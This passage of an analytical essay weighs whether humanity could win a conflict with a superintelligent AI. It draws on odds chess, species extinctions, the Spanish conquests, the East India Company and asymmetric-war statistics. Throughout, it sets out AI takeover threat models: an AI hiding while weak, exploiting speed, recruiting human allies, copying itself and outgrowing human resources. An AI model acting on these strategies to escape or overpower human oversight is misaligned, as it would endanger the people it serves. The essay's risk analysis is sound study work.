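Weaker players did worse still. Blass (2024) counted 216 losses, 4 draws and 1 win for one online player at knight odds in *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, a person needs to be close to international master, the rank below grandmaster, to break even in blitz when Leela starts without its queen. The extra queen that was ample for titotal against Stockfish would therefore be far too little against Leela at that speed.

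Nakamura's two matches give a rough estimate of how much the extra material is worth. By the Elo formula, his 2 points out of 16 at knight odds correspond to a gap of about 340 rating points, and his 4.5 out of 14 at rook odds to a gap of about 130. So removing a rook instead of a knight was worth about 200 points to him, though he also had the first move more often in the rook match and Leela had slightly better hardware. That agrees with Leela Chess Zero's estimates for slow chess, where a player needs a rating of about 2,600 for an even match at knight odds and about 2,400 at rook odds.

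Extra thinking time helped the humans three times as much as getting a rook instead of a knight. Leela played at blitz speed even in the slow games, so the longer limits mostly benefited the humans. At rook odds, Leela performed at about 2,900 against people playing blitz and about 2,300 against people playing slowly, a difference of about 600 points. If a conflict with an AI worked similarly, people would gain more from slowing it down than from a modest increase in their resources, and the AI would try to fight where decisions had to be quick.

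People had to play very well to win, even with plenty of time. Everyone who won at rook odds in Jerusalem scored at least 97% on Lichess's measure of accuracy, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. Draws were easier, because the bots often allow one by repeating moves when they are still far behind. People in a real conflict might welcome a draw, unless the AI could use the pause to get stronger.

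### How a stronger player comes back from behind

More search doesn't necessarily help a bot that starts at a disadvantage. At the time of the Benjamin match, the queen-odds bot examined only 800 positions a move, and the knight-odds bot started the match with 20,000. Kaufman (2025) explains that if the engine searches much deeper, it rates every move as losing and picks the one that would hold out longest against another engine. With a shallower search, it will still try moves whose refutation a person will probably miss. After Benjamin won the first two games, Kaufman's team raised the knight-odds bot's limit to 30,000, since a player with an hour on the clock sees further than one with three minutes. The bot won one of the remaining games and lost none, though he says this may have been luck.

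The bots also avoid trades, because trades would make their disadvantage proportionally larger. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds chess, playing the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, and that the side giving odds often has to make its position even worse to create winning chances.

Shin thought KataGo was "too perfect" and didn't take desperate risks when it was behind. If he is right, a Go program trained on human mistakes, as Leela was, might do better with the same handicap, and two stones might not be enough. A superintelligence would presumably be better than KataGo at predicting its opponents' mistakes, so results against ordinary engines probably overstate how much a head start would help humans against it.

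### Would the head start carry over to a conflict?

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared people fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. He thinks the details of the fight hardly matter because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". The blogger titotal, who quotes him, replies that an amateur with an extra queen can beat the chess program Stockfish, and that people who discovered a hostile AI early could have a much bigger advantage than that. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the EA Forum, also uses chess to argue that "superintelligence is not omnipotence", but accepts that DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero could easily defeat all of humanity combined. In chess, then, extra pieces make up for weaker play much better than extra people thinking about the moves.

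The argument for the human side has three steps: a big enough head start offsets any gap in skill, people would begin with an enormous head start, and they could use it before the AI caught up. The chess results support the first step, at least for chess. Miles's argument can't be right as a general rule, since it would apply equally to Stockfish without a queen. People would have an enormous head start over a new AI on the day it starts, though nobody knows how to convert armies and power stations into rating points. titotal thinks having 30% more people would fall far short of a queen's advantage, because human generals have won battles while vastly outnumbered.

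A head start is worth less to a weak player. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, puts an extra knight at around a thousand rating points for an international master but only about 50 for an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon blunder a piece anyway. A commenter on titotal's post gives a similar example from strategy video games, where the computer often gets extra resources at higher difficulty levels but good human players still reliably beat it. Masters know how to use an extra piece because they have studied chess for years. Nobody has practised fighting a superintelligence, so people might use their advantage more like the child than the master.

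They would also have trouble using all of it at once. A chess player can move any piece on their side, but billions of owners would first have to cooperate. Much of what they own would be like titotal's rook in the corner, valuable in principle but no help early in the fight. An AI might also take some of it from them by hiring people or breaking into their computers. Shogi, or Japanese chess, may be a better comparison in this respect, because a player can put captured pieces back on the board as their own.

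The largest difference is probably that nobody can acquire new pieces in an odds game, except by promoting a pawn. An AI could earn money or steal it. If people start with R times as many resources as the AI, and the AI takes a time T to double its resources relative to theirs, then

time to catch up = T × log₂(R)

If humans start with 10,000 times the AI's resources and the AI doubles its relative resources every year, it catches up in about 13 years. Making the head start ten times as large adds only another 3.3 years. If the AI could double its relative resources every month, it would catch up in about 13 months. Growth at that rate would be hard to miss, and people could refuse to trade with the AI or seize what it had earned, as Christiano expected them to do to a firm that grew too large. Without such intervention, even a large lead in resources can disappear fairly quickly.

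People would also need to know that the conflict had started. In chess both players see every move, but titotal accepts that secret information, new technology and defections favour the more intelligent side. Another commenter on the post objects that catching a hostile AI early would itself require outwitting it. Even a very capable system could be caught by accident or while it was still weak, so the commenter goes too far in claiming that a superintelligence wouldn't reveal itself until it was sure of winning. But OpenAI needed nine days to begin containing agents that were far from superintelligent, so people can't take early detection for granted.

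A chess engine also can't invent a new kind of piece, whereas an AI might use a weapon or a method of fraud that nobody had thought to prepare for. Shin's month of preparation was undone even by a legal move on a board both players could see.

Some differences favour people. People could have a much larger advantage than any chess handicap, particularly if they found the AI while it was running on a few computers they could still switch off. They could also bring in new resources, including any AI tools that still worked for them. And the AI would have less practice than the game programs did, because it couldn't learn by losing real wars any more than people could. Leela's odds bots had played more than a million games by December 2025, and their developers could change the settings after a defeat.

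## What happened to species that met a more intelligent one?

Animals have met stronger rivals without the kind of rules that protect the weaker player in chess and Go. Yudkowsky and Soares's favourite example is the dodo, a flightless bird from Mauritius. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine films made by dodos, in which the human invaders have a fatal flaw, such as an existential angst that makes them freeze long enough for the dodos to peck them to death. In reality, they say, the humans' bigger brains were simply an advantage in "a military conflict with bird brains".

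The dodo's extinction was hardly a military conflict. According to *Bone histology sheds new light on the ecology of the dodo* (Angst, Chinsamy and colleagues, 2017), Dutch sailors first described the bird in 1598, and it died out between 1662 and 1693. The last sighting that most experts accept was in 1662. The ornithologist Anthony Cheke thinks later reports describe the red rail, another flightless bird, which people had started calling a dodo, according to Live Science's *Dodo Tales*. Julian Hume, who studies extinct birds, thinks dodos survived until about 1690. On either view, they died out less than a century after the Dutch arrived.

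Sailors certainly ate dodos, which were large and unafraid of people. BirdLife International's *Dodo Raphus cucullatus* (2024) attributes the extinction to both hunting and the animals people brought with them, and notes that hunting is the cause most often cited. Angst and colleagues hold introduced mammals primarily responsible, especially monkeys, deer, pigs and rats. The Harvard Museum of Natural History agrees that these animals did more damage than hunting and deforestation. Dogs killed adult dodos, while rats, monkeys and cats ate the eggs and chicks. By one estimate, no more than 50 people lived on Mauritius at any time in the 17th century, so it seems unlikely that they killed every dodo themselves.

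Human intelligence got the ships to Mauritius, but pigs and rats probably did most of the damage to the dodo after that. The dodo was also very vulnerable because it couldn't fly, laid a single egg and lived nowhere else. Scans of its braincase suggest that it was about as intelligent as a modern pigeon, according to the Natural History Museum's *The dodo bird*, and pigeons do very well in cities full of people. *Mauritian snail shells show evidence of extinct predators* reports that 41% of native bird species on Mauritius died out, so more than half survived the same invaders. Islands make up 3.5% of the Earth's area but account for close to 90% of extinct birds, according to *Novel plant–frugivore network on Mauritius*. If the gap in intelligence alone had decided which birds survived, birds on the continents should have done just as badly.

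This weakens the dodo as evidence that intelligence wins fights, but it isn't reassuring, because the dodo died out without anyone needing to outwit it or even wanting it gone. An AI could likewise harm people mainly through side effects, such as the heat and pollution from its factories. People are much better placed than dodos to notice the danger and respond, and they live on every continent. The dodo's extinction shows how quickly a defenceless species can disappear, but it is little evidence of what would happen to a species that can fight back.

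### Hunting, climate and the large mammals

About 50,000 years ago there were 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed more than a tonne. Only 11 remain, according to a 2024 review led by the ecologist Jens-Christian Svenning. Australia had lost most of its large animals by about 40,000 years ago, and North America lost its mammoths and giant ground sloths roughly 13,000 to 11,000 years ago. *Scientists' warning*, a review of the threats to island wildlife, says the extinctions on the continents began when humans reached Australia and the Americas.

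Climate change makes it hard to tell how many extinctions humans caused. *The Biophysical Effects of Neolithic Island Colonization* reports that 88.9% of the mammal species unique to the Mediterranean islands disappeared around the time hunter-gatherers settled there, but this was also when the last ice age ended. In 2021, Mathew Stewart and colleagues compared radiocarbon dates from North America with climate records. They found that the decline of large animals tracked changes in temperature but not the growth of the human population. Fossil footprints in New Mexico suggest that people were there more than 20,000 years ago. If so, they lived alongside mammoths for thousands of years before the mammoths died out.

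Svenning and colleagues reply that large animals had survived earlier climate swings of a similar size. In 2024, James Chatters and colleagues also reported direct evidence that people ate a lot of mammoth. They analysed the bones of a small child who died in Montana about 12,800 years ago, and estimated that mammoth made up more than a third of the mother's diet. Climate is an even poorer explanation for the extinction of the moa, the giant flightless birds of New Zealand. They died out within about two centuries after Polynesian settlers arrived, and the settlers probably numbered only a few thousand at the time.

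People may have done harm in ways other than hunting. On Madagascar, every native animal heavier than 10 kg is now extinct, including lemurs the size of gorillas. *Late Holocene spread of pastoralism coincides with endemic megafaunal extinction on Madagascar* assumes that people were there by 2,000 to 1,600 years ago, yet most populations of large animals crashed only about 1,000 years ago. The large animals may therefore have coexisted with people for centuries before something changed, possibly the arrival of large herds of cattle. The study examines whether competition from introduced grazing animals contributed to the crash.

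People probably caused most of the extinctions on islands and at least a large share of those on the continents, where a changing climate may have made some species more vulnerable. Africa lost less than a quarter of its groups of large mammals, whereas North America lost more than two thirds. The usual explanation is that African animals evolved alongside humans and became wary of them as human hunting improved. If that is right, an AI that improved slowly would be less dangerous than one that was highly capable from the start, because people would have time to learn from its early attacks, though perhaps far less than the hundreds of thousands of years that African animals had.

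### Neanderthals

Neanderthals were much closer to modern humans in intelligence than dodos or mammoths were. They lived in Europe and western Asia, made complex tools and had brains about as large as ours. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. In 2014, the archaeologists Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks reviewed the supposed signs of Neanderthal inferiority, including worse weapons and a narrower diet, and found little support for them.

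Population size may have mattered more. In 2024, a team led by Joshua Akey of Princeton University used DNA to estimate a breeding population of about 2,400 Neanderthals, down from an earlier estimate of 3,400. The total population would have been larger, but probably still small and scattered. Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated small populations in 2019 and found that inbreeding, bad luck and trouble finding mates could have put Neanderthals at considerable risk of extinction even without competition from modern humans.

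In 2020, the climate scientist Axel Timmermann used a computer model to simulate the Neanderthals' extinction. Neither abrupt climate change nor interbreeding was enough to make them disappear at the right time. He could reproduce the timing only by giving modern humans a substantial competitive advantage. The model can't show whether that advantage came from better reasoning, better tools or larger social groups.

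Some Neanderthals had children with modern humans. Most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa have about 1% to 2% Neanderthal DNA, and a 2024 genetic study dated most of the interbreeding to a roughly 7,000-year period that began about 50,500 years ago. Interbreeding has no obvious equivalent between people and machines. The Neanderthals' small population is more relevant, because a group that keeps growing could slowly replace another without being much more intelligent or fighting a war, and an AI might be able to run millions of copies of itself. However, people would start with a far larger population than the Neanderthals had.

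### The gorilla problem

Stuart Russell's "gorilla problem" is the question of whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the human lineage, and gorillas' future now depends largely on what humans do. In *Human Compatible* (2019), as Emmons quotes him, Russell says that our control over other species "is a result of our intelligence". In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he reasons that machines more intelligent than people would therefore be more powerful too.

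Gorillas are still alive, but not because they can resist humans. People have a decisive advantage over gorillas, whether they use it to clear forests or to protect the animals. A large survey published in 2018 estimated that there were about 360,000 western gorillas and that their number was falling by 2.7% a year, a rate that would halve the population in about 25 years. Hunting, Ebola and the loss of forest all contribute to the decline. Mountain gorillas almost died out in the 1980s, but conservation has brought them back to around 1,000, according to the website Information Matters.

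In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith calls this kind of argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice, so a large lead in intelligence doesn't always bring control. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, may have crossed a threshold at which a species can keep inventing new ways to change its environment. A superintelligence would be well past any such threshold, because it would by definition be better than people at research.

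A less intelligent species can still outperform a more intelligent one at a narrow task. In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University reported a memory test on a young chimpanzee called Ayumu. Five numerals appeared at random places on a touchscreen and then turned into white squares, which Ayumu had to touch in the order of the numerals they had replaced. When the numerals stayed visible for 0.65 seconds, he and a group of university students both got about 80% of the trials right. At 0.21 seconds, the students' score fell to about 40%, while Ayumu's hardly changed.

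Ayumu had practised far more than the students, so the comparison may not have been fair. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported in 2009 that two people could match his accuracy after practice, and Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson got similar results with two students the following year. So it isn't clear that chimpanzees have better memories than people, even for this task.

Even if chimpanzees do remember the positions of five numerals better than people, they are still endangered, because that ability doesn't help them stop a logging company. An AI that surpassed people only at a task like this, or only at Go, would be in much the same position. Likewise, if people turned out to have one mental ability that a superintelligence lacked, they would still need a way to use it to win.

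### Rats, mosquitoes and smallpox

Some species thrive despite human opposition. Rats travelled on people's ships and helped to destroy the dodo. Rats and cats have been the worst introduced predators for native birds, according to *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions*. People have spent centuries trying to get rid of rats, but in a 2025 study of 16 cities, Jonathan Richardson and colleagues found that rat numbers were rising in 11.

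Malaria is a much deadlier example. The parasite that causes it has no brain, and the mosquitoes that carry it have tiny ones. The World Health Organization's *World Malaria Report 2025* estimates that there were 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024. People have insecticides, drugs, treated bed nets and now vaccines, but mosquitoes have evolved resistance to many of the insecticides, and in some places the parasites have become partly resistant to the main drugs.

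Fast breeding makes these species hard to eliminate. Suppose people kill a share k of a population each year, and the survivors then multiply by a factor R before the next year's campaign. The population holds steady if (1 − k) × R = 1, so the largest yearly loss it can withstand is

k = 1 − 1/R

Rats with plenty of food can multiply tenfold in a year, so they could survive losing 90% of their population every year. A human population growing by 4% a year, which is about as fast as any country has grown through births, could survive losing only 3.8% a year.

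People also evolve far too slowly to become resistant to a new weapon, because a human generation takes more than 20 years, compared with a few weeks for a mosquito. They would have to invent defences instead, and an AI might invent ways around them faster. In a conflict, the AI would resemble a pest more than people would, because it could copy itself quickly, hide in many computers and recover from heavy losses. Human efforts to control rats and malaria may be better evidence that people would struggle to remove an AI than that they could survive one.

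Pests also benefit from people's limited commitment to fighting them. Governments and donors spent $3.9 billion on malaria in 2024, less than half of what the World Health Organization had called for. Serious efforts against suitable targets have sometimes succeeded completely. Smallpox still infected more than 10 million people a year when the organisation stepped up its campaign in 1967. The last natural case was in 1977, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The virus had no animal host, its victims were easy to recognise, and a single dose of vaccine gave good protection, so teams could find each outbreak and vaccinate everyone around it.

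Like smallpox and unlike malaria, people are easy to find. Still, killing billions of people on every continent would be far harder than wiping out the dodo, which lived on one island, and some people might survive for a long time in remote places. But if people lived in a world run by machines the way rats live in cities, without controlling it, they would have lost the contest even if their numbers were growing.

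In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, David Klotz (2026) questions whether general intelligence helps a species survive in the long run. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and mass extinctions haven't favoured clever species. But horseshoe crabs spent almost all of that time without humans around, so their survival is weak evidence of how they would do in a conflict with an intelligent opponent. Klotz also argues that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that creates existential threats to the species that has it. He claims only that its long-term value is uncertain, and he thinks an artificial version would inherit the same risk, though that wouldn't help humans if an AI destroyed itself after defeating them.

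### Culture or individual brainpower?

All these comparisons assume that humans came to dominate other animals because they were more intelligent. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes this dominance mostly to culture. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that people learn from one another so well that useful knowledge accumulates over generations, until a group can do things that none of its members could have worked out alone.

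One of Henrich's examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They survived for a while on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate. The Yandruwandha prepared it in a way that removed most of its toxin, but the explorers didn't follow all the steps. They grew weaker even when they had plenty to eat, and both died. Their companion John King lived because the Yandruwandha looked after him. The explorers' intelligence didn't make up for their lack of local knowledge. Carlsmith, citing Henrich, accepts that an uneducated person alone would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

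Tests on young children support Henrich's view. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of problems to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children were no better than the chimpanzees at problems about space, quantities and causes, but they did about twice as well at social tasks such as learning from a demonstration. This suggests that an unusual talent for social learning appears early. It doesn't mean that adults reason no better than apes, because two-year-olds are still developing.

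*Scientists’ warning* notes that *Homo sapiens* has lived on islands for at least 50,000 years, but that the early impact was moderate and hard to separate from environmental change. The damage became clear only in roughly the last 12,000 years, after people had developed farming, new technology and better boats. Human brains changed little over that period, so something else must explain most of the increase in damage. Human societies have also conquered one another despite having similar brains.

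If Henrich is right, a single AI cleverer than any person might be more like Burke in the desert than like humans among gorillas, because it would face a civilization with accumulated knowledge, which no gorilla ever had. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) likewise says that no species has been more successful than humans at going beyond what an individual can do. This supports Grace's doubt that one very clever system could outdo a whole society.

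It is much weaker against many AIs, especially if they can share what they learn. Language models already start with much of humanity's written knowledge, so an AI wouldn't need to repeat thousands of years of cultural development. Carlsmith points out that AI agents could also form groups and invent technology. They would have less access to practical skills that nobody has written down, such as keeping an old power station running, but they could ask, watch or hire people who have those skills.

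Culture also depends on some kind of intelligence. In the 1930s, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their son for nine months. Gua learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never to speak. Apes can't acquire human culture just by growing up in a human home. If a small difference in the ability to learn from others eventually gave humans so much power over chimpanzees, an AI that learned from others much better than people do could build up its own knowledge much faster. Henrich's theory changes which abilities matter most, but it doesn't show that people would keep their advantage.

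### No gorilla designed a human

Carlsmith thinks the more important difference is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people will control many aspects of how they build and empower AI. An article in the Taipei Times (2024) draws the same contrast with gorillas, whose ancestors gave rise to humans by chance, whereas if people create machines that outsmart them, they will do so deliberately.

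Developers have a real advantage because they can decide what to train a model on, test it in simulation before release, limit what it can reach and choose how many copies to make. Gorillas had no such control over early humans. People have deliberately shaped other species by breeding dogs and cattle, but none of those became more intelligent than its breeders, so there is no precedent for shaping something that becomes more intelligent than we are.

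Carlsmith himself replies that having some control over the process doesn't guarantee the intended result. Developers choose a training method and then find out what it produces, which is more like breeding an animal than designing a bridge. The comparison is more worrying given that evolution selected people for having descendants, yet they invented contraception. If a conflict occurred, developers would also have already failed to give the AI the goals they wanted, though they might have had more success in limiting its access to weapons or money.

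How long people can keep this advantage depends on who designs new AI models. So far, people have made the main decisions about each one. If AI systems took over that work, people would have less control over each generation than over the one before, and their position would become more like the gorillas'.

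## What happened to societies and institutions that met stronger ones?

When one human society conquers another, both sides have the same kind of brain, so these cases show how far a lead in weapons, planning or organisation can go without a gap in intelligence. In Mexico and Peru, a few hundred Spaniards ended up ruling empires of millions.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He fought some of the peoples he met, recruited others who resented Aztec rule, entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, and took the emperor Moctezuma hostage. The governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez with a force twice as large to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and took the survivors into his own army. In the summer of 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. Cortés came back the following May with about 1,000 Spaniards and between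 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, and the city fell in August.

Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. The Inca Empire was larger than the Aztec one, but it was suffering from an epidemic and a civil war. Pizarro ambushed Atahualpa at a meeting, gave orders through him for months, killed him and ruled through puppets. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake the capital. The last Inca stronghold fell in 1572.

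Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 project, concludes from these events that an AI might not need miraculous weapons to take over. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), he notes that the Spaniards had a tiny share of the world's resources, knew very little about the countries they invaded and kept fighting one another. Their technology and cunning were better than their opponents', "but not that much better". Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the side with advisers wins but the advisers end up as the real rulers.

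Kokotajlo thinks the Spaniards' better equipment was important but doesn't explain the conquests on its own. He doesn't think 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his weapons, trained them and left. He concludes that the Spaniards also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests such as the Canary Islands. But the local warriors might instead have failed because they had old enemies, whereas the Spaniards were newcomers whom each city could hope to use against its neighbours.

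### Disease and local allies

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall attributes the conquistadors' success mainly to disease, divisions among native peoples and steel weapons. He thinks expeditions like Cortés's would probably have failed if any one of these had been missing. Even on the lowest estimate, nearly 99% of the army that took Tenochtitlan was native. Restall also doubts Cortés's claim that he controlled Moctezuma for months. Conquistadors wrote to the Spanish crown in the hope of rewards, so they had a reason to exaggerate. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, adds that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and the native people as childlike.

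A commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued that disease was the main cause, citing estimates that it killed 90% to 95% of the native population. Those deaths occurred over many decades, continuing long after the conquest. Smallpox did strike Tenochtitlan between the Spaniards' expulsion and their return, and it killed Moctezuma's successor, but it also killed many of Cortés's allies.

Kokotajlo responded by limiting his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the limit after reading three long history books. One of the guesses he had posted beforehand, in *predictions questions about conquistadors*, was that disease mattered in Peru mostly because it reduced the number of native troops and started the civil war. If so, disease mattered a great deal, because without the civil war Pizarro would have met a united empire. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*,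 Kokotajlo said his overall opinion hadn't changed.

His best reply to the argument about disease is a third case, that of Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the early 1500s. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, somewhat more than Cortés, and the states he fought sometimes had more cannons than he did. No epidemic helped him, though local allies did. But he only wanted ports, and he conquered no empires. He also failed to take Aden in 1513, so the Portuguese never fully closed the Red Sea trade route.

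An AI could probably form similar alliances. Karnofsky suggests in his Cold Takes post that AIs could promise better treatment to people who helped them early, or make a deal with a government to protect their territory. Countries and companies already compete over AI, and any of them might think it was using an AI against a rival, much as the people of Tlaxcala, Cortés's most important allies, used the Spaniards against the Aztecs. The AIs might not need to be fully united, since the conquistadors won while fighting one another.

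Seizing a leader would probably achieve less today, because most modern states can replace a president faster than the Incas could replace an emperor. Disease would be a much greater danger, since no germ can infect a computer. An AI would also know its opponents far better than Cortés knew his, because it would have learned from their books. Unlike the Aztecs and Incas, people today can study earlier conquests and think about the danger in advance.

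### Does the better-armed side usually win?

In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an army with machine guns usually beats an army without them. Two battles in Africa, fought 30 months apart, are often described as opposites. The figures are approximate, especially those for the defenders.

| | Adwa, Ethiopia, 1 March 1896 | Omdurman, Sudan, 2 September 1898 |
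|---|---|---|
| Invaders | 17,700 Italian and Eritrean troops | 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops |
| Defenders | 100,000 Ethiopians | 50,000 Sudanese |
| Invaders killed | 6,000 to 7,000 | 50 |
| Defenders killed | 4,000 to 7,000 | More than 10,000 |
| Winner | Defenders | Invaders |

At Omdurman, the invaders had machine guns, modern rifles, artillery and gunboats on the Nile. Most of the defenders had spears, swords or old guns, and they charged across open ground in daylight. More than 200 defenders died for every soldier the invaders lost.

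The Ethiopians at Adwa were well armed too, so their victory isn't really an exception to Yudkowsky and Soares's rule. Emperor Menelik II had spent years buying rifles and artillery, some of them from Italy. The Italian brigades also lost touch with one another during a night march, so the Ethiopians could defeat them separately. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that year, then invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas and took the capital within eight months. British-led forces and Ethiopian fighters drove the Italians out in 1941. A victory over a hostile AI might be as temporary as the one at Adwa if the AI survived and kept improving.

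The Mapuche of southern Chile kept Spain out for much longer. Lautaro, a young Mapuche who had worked for the Spanish governor Pedro de Valdivia, used what he had learned to defeat and kill Valdivia in 1553. The Mapuche became skilled horsemen, and in an uprising that began in 1598 they destroyed the Spanish towns south of the Biobío River. Spain accepted the river as a border in 1641. The Mapuche had no capital or emperor for an invader to seize, and their land offered too little wealth to justify an endless war. They stayed independent until the Chilean army, which had modern rifles and railways, completed its conquest in 1883.

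Ethiopia and the Mapuche both survived partly by adopting their enemies' weapons or methods, but later lost to enemies that had improved faster.

### Two hundred unequal wars

Counting all the wars of a certain kind is better evidence than comparing famous ones. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), examined 200 wars between 1800 and 2003 in which one side was much more powerful than the other. He measured power by multiplying population by the size of the armed forces, and halved the stronger side's figure because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere:

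power ratio = (strong side's population × its armed forces ÷ 2) / (weak side's population × its armed forces)

He included wars with a ratio of at least 5, so before the halving the strong side had at least ten times as much power. A side could qualify with only 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers, since 3.2 × 3.2 is about 10. The formula leaves out weapons, so the data can't directly test the claim about machine guns.

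The stronger side won 71.5% of the wars, but its record worsened over time.

| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 51.2% |

The weaker side won 22 of the 43 wars after 1950, so a single different result would have reversed its majority. The general trend is much clearer.

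The totals also include two wars that began after 1999, in Afghanistan and Iraq, and the percentages add up only if both count as wins for the stronger side. The Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021. Reclassifying that war would hardly change the overall figure, but whether a war counts as a win can depend on when the outcome is judged.

Arreguín-Toft explains the results by how each side fights. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one, such as guerrilla warfare, aims to wear down the enemy's will to continue. In his data, as reproduced in the French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture Arreguín-Toft* (2013), the stronger side won 76.8% of the 151 wars in which both sides used the same kind of strategy. When they used different kinds, the weaker side won 14 of 22 wars (63.6%), which is a small number of cases to support the explanation.

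*How a superpower can end up losing to the little guys* (Arreguín-Toft, 2007) describes guerrilla warfare as giving up protection of the population to gain time. The weaker side suffers terribly but keeps fighting until the stronger side decides that winning isn't worth what it would take. France left Indochina in 1954, the United States left Vietnam in 1973 and the Soviet Union left Afghanistan in 1989. All three could go home, and their survival had never been at stake.

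An AI fighting for control of the world might have nowhere to withdraw to and no voters to grow tired of the war. Delay would also help it if its resources were growing faster than people's. Guerrillas do badly against an opponent willing to attack the civilians who support them. Arreguín-Toft calls this "barbarism" and classes it as an indirect strategy, so wars between a ruthless power and guerrillas belong to the group of 151 wars, most of which the stronger side won. Some of the guerrillas who won had help from a superpower, as the North Vietnamese did from the Soviet Union, but people fighting every advanced AI at once would have no such patron.

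At the start of a conflict, the AI would be the weaker side by Arreguín-Toft's measure, or by any measure of wealth and weapons. It might hide, avoid open battle and wait. Unlike the Americans in Vietnam, people couldn't withdraw, so they would have a much stronger reason to keep fighting.

### A company that became a government

The East India Company gained control of Bengal more through deals than battles, which makes it a better comparison for an AI than most armies. English merchants founded it in 1600 to trade with Asia. By the 1750s it had fortified trading posts in India and its own soldiers, but it needed local rulers' permission to do business.

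In 1756 Siraj ud-Daula, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured the East India Company's settlement at Calcutta. The company's commander, Robert Clive, took it back and then joined some of the nawab's bankers and generals in a plot against him. At the Battle of Plassey in June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, and the nawab had about 50,000. One of the plotters, Mir Jafar, commanded a large part of the nawab's army and kept it out of the fight. The company lost only about 20 men and made Mir Jafar nawab.

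Mir Jafar had promised the company huge payments. When he struggled to make them, it replaced him with Mir Qasim, who built up a modern army and resisted. The company defeated Mir Qasim and his allies, including the Mughal emperor, at Buxar in 1764. The following year, the emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The company had gone from trader to ruler in eight years. It used the taxes to hire more soldiers, and by the early 1800s its army had about 200,000 men, most of them Indian.

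Many of the people who helped the company were sensibly pursuing their own interests. The bankers wanted to get rid of a ruler who threatened them, and Mir Jafar wanted the throne. The company's directors in London hadn't planned to conquer Bengal, and they often complained about the cost of wars. An AI could gain control in a similar way, by becoming useful to one faction after another. The people who could have stopped it by acting together might each have a good reason not to.

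The British Parliament kept control of the East India Company. It began to regulate the company more closely in 1773 and took over its territories in 1858, after a large rebellion in India. Parliament could do this because it controlled the company's charter, and the directors and most of the shareholders lived in Britain. The rulers of Bengal had no such power over the company. Governments might also be able to restrain a very powerful AI, as long as they still controlled something it needed.

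### How Japan avoided the same fate

Japan had kept most Westerners out for over two centuries when American warships arrived in 1853. Within five years it had signed treaties that limited its control over tariffs and exempted many foreigners from its courts. Some Japanese leaders tried to expel the foreigners by force. After British ships bombarded Kagoshima in 1863 and a fleet from four countries attacked Shimonoseki the next year, the domains that had fought them began buying Western guns and ships.

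Leaders from those domains helped overthrow the shogun, Japan's military ruler, in 1868. The new government, named after the emperor Meiji, abolished the domains, introduced conscription, hired thousands of foreign experts and sent senior officials abroad for almost two years to study other countries. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, and regained full control of its tariffs in 1911.

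This is probably the most encouraging case for people, because a country that began far behind caught up without first being conquered. But it had about 50 years to do so, and the Western powers were mostly interested in trade and had other wars to fight. Copying a stronger rival isn't always enough. China also bought modern weapons and ships from the 1860s onwards, with much worse results.

Japanese people could also learn to do anything their rivals could. People can't learn to think thousands of times as fast or make copies of themselves, so they would have to use AI to adopt an AI's methods. This would be like Japan relying on foreign officers to command its army in a war against the officers' own countries. Using AI this way could work only if the AI tools stayed loyal.

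### Horses and the tractor

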